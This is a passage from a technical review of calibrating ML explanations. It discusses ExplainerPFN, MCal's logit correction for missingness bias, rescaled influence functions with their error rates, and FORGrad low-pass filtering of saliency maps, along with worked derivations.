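ExplainerPFN beats the surrogate on four datasets, which is impressive for a method that is given no explanations. But it falls below the control's theoretical value on four others, and on the annealing and echocardiogram data its 95% interval includes that value. The control's actual correlations could be higher or lower, since real scores are often correlated. The abalone features, for example, have an average absolute correlation of 0.89. Anyone with the predictions and the reference scores could calculate the control's actual correlations.

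Fonseca and Stoyanovich also find that ExplainerPFN does worse on datasets with more features (rank correlation −0.83). The control's correlation falls with the number of features too, so part of this decline may come from the equal split rather than the network.

Their case study on health insurance in Alabama shows an error that the three steps cannot correct. ExplainerPFN's scores for education and income agreed well with SHAP's except in scale, but it overestimated the contributions of age. Correcting this would require a separate factor for age, and estimating that factor would require some exact scores. The overall correlation with four features was 0.32, again below the control's theoretical 0.5.

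The surrogates could use the equal split as well, since it requires only the predictions. A fair comparison would apply it to them too.

### Correcting a classifier's outputs

Methods such as SHAP and LIME remove features and record how the output changes. For images, removal often means covering part of the picture with black, which can distort the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are covered, although the tumour is still visible. An attribution computed from such outputs partly reflects the black patches.

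Earlier remedies fill the gaps with more realistic content, retrain the model on incomplete inputs or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its logits, the scores that it converts into class probabilities. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of logits $z$ with

$$Wz+b,$$

where $W$ is a square matrix with one row per class and $b$ is a list of offsets. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's original prediction for the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With the four classes of the brain data, $W$ and $b$ contain 20 numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features. For images they used 16 shares, which brings the total to 320 numbers, still far fewer than retraining would change.

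They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class for incomplete inputs and for complete ones. It is zero when the frequencies match. The next table summarises the comparisons.

| Alternative to MCal | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Uses average values, or deletes the words | Inconsistent across datasets |
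| Retraining | Fine-tunes the model with each feature missing half the time | Often a larger bias than MCal, sometimes a smaller one |
| Architecture | Uses attention masks, or built-in support for missing values | Often a larger bias than MCal, and on two tables apparently larger than with no remedy |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all the logits by one number | Larger bias than MCal |
| Platt scaling | Gives each class its own factor and offset | Larger bias than MCal |

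Retraining was competitive, leaving a divergence of only 0.0007 on the brain scans, 0.027 on the chest X-rays, 0.022 on the breast-tissue images and about 0.006 on each of the three tabular datasets.

The result for temperature scaling was predictable. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted classes, their frequencies and the measure stay the same. Platt scaling is a more informative comparison because its class offsets can change the predictions.

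MCal's advantage over retraining depends largely on fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single correction for all shares, it typically did worse than retraining, which also used one set of weights for every share. In longer training runs on the tabular data, retraining beat MCal in some settings, though the single correction sometimes beat retraining.

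Matching class frequencies is also a weak requirement, because a model could swap its predictions for two patients without changing the frequencies. Sridhar and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately and found that MCal did not reduce it, even on complete inputs.

### When an output correction is only a shift or a scale

Correcting the outputs may do no more for Shapley values than correcting the finished scores. Let $v(S)$ be one logit when only the features in $S$ are present. Suppose the correction is the same for every subset and does not mix classes, so that it replaces $v(S)$ with $kv(S)+c$. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ becomes

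$$\bigl[kv(S\cup\{i\})+c\bigr]-\bigl[kv(S)+c\bigr]=k\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The offset cancels, and every Shapley value is multiplied by $k$. Scaling the original attribution would give the same result without touching the model.

Now let the offset depend on how many features are present, so that $v(S)$ becomes $kv(S)+c_{|S|}$. The extra part of the marginal contribution is $c_{s+1}-c_s$, where $s$ is the size of $S$. There are $\binom{d-1}{s}$ subsets of size $s$ without feature $i$, each with the weight $s!(d-s-1)!/d!$. Together they have a weight of $1/d$, so the new Shapley value is

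$$k\phi_i+\frac1d\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}(c_{s+1}-c_s)=k\phi_i+\frac{c_d-c_0}{d}.$$

All the intermediate offsets cancel, and every feature's score shifts by the same amount. Suppose an image has 16 patches, and the correction adds 1.6 to the tumour logit when all of them are missing but nothing when all are present. Each patch's score then falls by 1.6/16 = 0.1, whatever the correction adds for partly covered images.

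MCal goes further than this in two ways. It can use a different factor, as well as a different offset, for each number of missing features. Suppose there are three features. The first raises the output by 3 more than the second when each is present alone, but by 2 less when the third is also present. The first feature's Shapley value is therefore higher by the average of 3 and −2, which is 0.5. If the correction doubles the outputs when two features are present and leaves them unchanged when only one is, the difference becomes the average of 3 and −4, which is −0.5, so the second feature now has the higher value.

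MCal also mixes the logits of different classes. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's score for a corrected logit is the sum of its scores for the original logits, weighted by one row of $W$. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to the tumour logit, and 3 and 0 to the healthy logit. If the corrected tumour logit is the original one minus half the healthy logit, the scores become 0.5 and 1, reversing their order. The extra information comes from the model's other outputs, which shifting or scaling the tumour scores does not use.

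All of this applies to logits. Converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so even a constant offset in one logit can change the probability's Shapley values by different amounts.

The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence on class frequencies. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency with a single correction, meaning that the model lost less confidence when only the highest-ranked patches remained. But MCal changes how the model responds to incomplete images, so sufficiency could improve even if the ranking stayed the same. Testing a random ranking on both versions of the model would measure that effect.

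Sridhar and colleagues also show a medical question for which GPT-4o-mini's most influential words changed with MCal. "Hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance, and "suprapubic" lost some of its dominance. They call for experts to check whether such changes are improvements. An affine correction with a factor below 1 and a positive shift would also raise low scores and lower high ones, so only a change in the words' ranking would prove that MCal did more.

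### One factor for each training example

The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ that Rubinstein and Hopkins apply to each training example's influence score follows from using the curvature of the loss without that example. In logistic regression, example $i$ with features $x_i$ adds $w_ix_ix_i^{\top}$ to the total curvature $H$, where $w_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability. Its gradient is a multiple of $x_i$, so the only new quantity they need is the inverse of the reduced curvature applied to $x_i$:

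$$\bigl(H-w_ix_ix_i^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}x_i=\frac{H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=w_i\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i .$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $H-w_ix_ix_i^{\top}$ gives $(x_i-h_ix_i)/(1-h_i)=x_i$, which confirms the equation. The estimated parameter change keeps its direction and grows by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)$. The same derivation works for other generalized linear models, with a different $w_i$.

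Unlike a common positive scale, the factors can change the ranking. Suppose two examples have influence scores of 10 and 9 and leverages $h_i$ of 0.1 and 0.4. The rescaled scores are 11.1 and 15, so the second example moves ahead.

The size of the factors depends mainly on the number of parameters $d$ and the number of examples $n$. Without regularisation, the leverages sum to $d$, so their average is $d/n$. With 512 parameters and 1,600 sound recordings, the average is 0.32, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. With the same number of parameters and 40,000 film reviews, the average is 0.013 and the factor is close to 1.

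Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with the results of retraining on five classification tasks covering images, email and sound. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained a logistic regression, and recorded changes in its predictions and losses. Some removed sets were random, while others contained similar examples or examples with high estimated influence. Both kinds of non-random set are harder cases because their examples tend to have effects in the same direction.

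The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results in nearly every setting, while plain influence functions usually underestimated the effects. On the sound recordings, even the rescaled estimates were visibly inaccurate. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than parameters, or when regularisation was strong, because a single example then contributes little to the curvature.

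The experiments did not test multiplying all the scores by the same number, which would probably have done well on tasks where most examples have similar leverages. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this similarity to explain why influence functions often rank the removed sets well despite underestimating the effects of removing them.

The task of telling cats from dogs is the clearest exception. Plain influence functions ranked the removed sets incorrectly because their error depended on how the researchers had chosen each set. The rescaled estimates stayed accurate, so on this task the separate factors corrected errors that no common scale could.

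The separate factors also matter for single unusual examples. In another test, the researchers added a mislabelled image to the training data and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. Plain influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled version was much closer. Someone who relied on the plain scores to screen for sabotaged data could therefore miss a harmful image.

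### One factor for all the examples

The rescaled estimate for a set of $k$ examples adds up the estimates for removing each one alone. Each term allows for the curvature that its own example supplies but not for the curvature lost with the other $k-1$. If the examples are random, removing them takes away about $k/n$ of the total curvature, so the parameters should move further by a factor of about

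$$\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins added this factor and called the result doubly rescaled influence functions. When 5% of the data is missing, the factor is 1.053. It is the same for all sets of the same size, so it cannot change their ranking. It is an ordinary scale that can be fitted without retraining.

They derived error rates for logistic regression with normally distributed features. Their reference point is the Newton step, an estimate that takes more computation because it recalculates the curvature for every removed set. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and assume that $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

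| Distance in parameters | Random removals, average | Worst-case removals |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retraining | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Plain influence to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Rescaled influence to Newton step | at most $(kd+k^{3/2}d^{1/2})/n^2$ | at most $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Doubly rescaled influence to Newton step | at most $kd/n^2$ | at most $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |

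Removing $k$ random examples moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$. For plain influence, the first term in the random column is this distance times $k/n$, the share of curvature lost with the set, and the second is this distance times $d/n$, the average leverage. The separate factors account for the leverage, and the global factor accounts for the lost curvature.

For random removals, the global factor matters most when $k$ is larger than $d$. If $k$ is 16 times $d$, the factor removes a term about four times the remaining rate, ignoring constants. A researcher who compared the Newton step with rescaled influence functions on large random sets would see a clear advantage for the Newton step, but a single known multiplier would largely reproduce that advantage.

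For worst-case removals, the global factor does not improve the rate. An adversary can choose examples that supply most of the curvature in a few directions, so scaling every direction equally is the wrong correction. According to the theorem, the rescaled version is already about as good as the Newton step for these removals.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested random removals on synthetic data and film reviews. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled version were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large sets. The synthetic experiment used 65,536 examples and 512 parameters. Since 512 is larger than $\sqrt n = 256$, the result suggests that the pattern extends beyond the theorem's assumptions.

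### Filtering a saliency map

A simple correction for images can use the position of each score, which a shift or a scale ignores. The plain gradient of a classifier's output often looks grainy. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced much of the grain to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the backward pass, the gradient goes only to that value's position, which creates a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it, so the grain comes largely from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

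The FORGrad method applies a low-pass filter to the gradient, which removes rapid variation between neighbouring pixels and keeps broader patterns. The only number to fit is the cut-off frequency, chosen for each combination of network and attribution method to maximise the insertion score minus the deletion score on training images. On three ImageNet classifiers, filtering consistently improved gradient-based methods and made them competitive with methods that run the model hundreds or thousands of times per image.

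A filter is a stronger baseline than a shift or a scale because it changes each score according to the neighbouring scores, and so can change the pixel ranking that insertion and deletion depend on. A standard low-pass filter preserves the map's average, which is the only thing a shift changes. If the original scores have the right sum, the filtered scores therefore have it too.

The obvious baseline for FORGrad is to apply the same filter to the finished saliency map. The two are identical for a signed gradient map, but the order matters when the method takes absolute values, as many saliency methods do. Suppose the true gradient is 1 on an object and 0 elsewhere, and the checkerboard alternately adds and subtracts 2. Neighbouring pixels then alternate between 3 and −1 on the object, and between 2 and −2 elsewhere.

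| Order of steps | On the object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average neighbours, then take absolute values | 1 | 0 |
| Take absolute values, then average neighbours | 2 | 2 |

Filtering before taking absolute values recovers the object, but the reverse order erases it, and no later filter, shift or scale can bring it back. When the grain is weaker than the signal, both orders find the object, so filtering the finished map may still give part of the gain. The best cut-off for a finished map may differ from the best one for the gradient, so an experimenter should fit it separately.

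Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether the filter removes useful information by using gradients to predict how the model's output responds to small changes in the image. Filtered gradients were almost as accurate as the originals, and more accurate than zero gradients, shuffled gradients or random noise. The discarded detail therefore had little to do with the model's local behaviour.

That does not fully explain the better insertion and deletion scores. A smooth map ranks neighbouring pixels together, so insertion restores connected patches instead of scattered dots, and the partial images may resemble natural images more closely. That alone could raise the insertion score, even if the map described the model no better. Filtering a map of random scores with the same cut-off would show how much of the improvement comes from smoothness alone.
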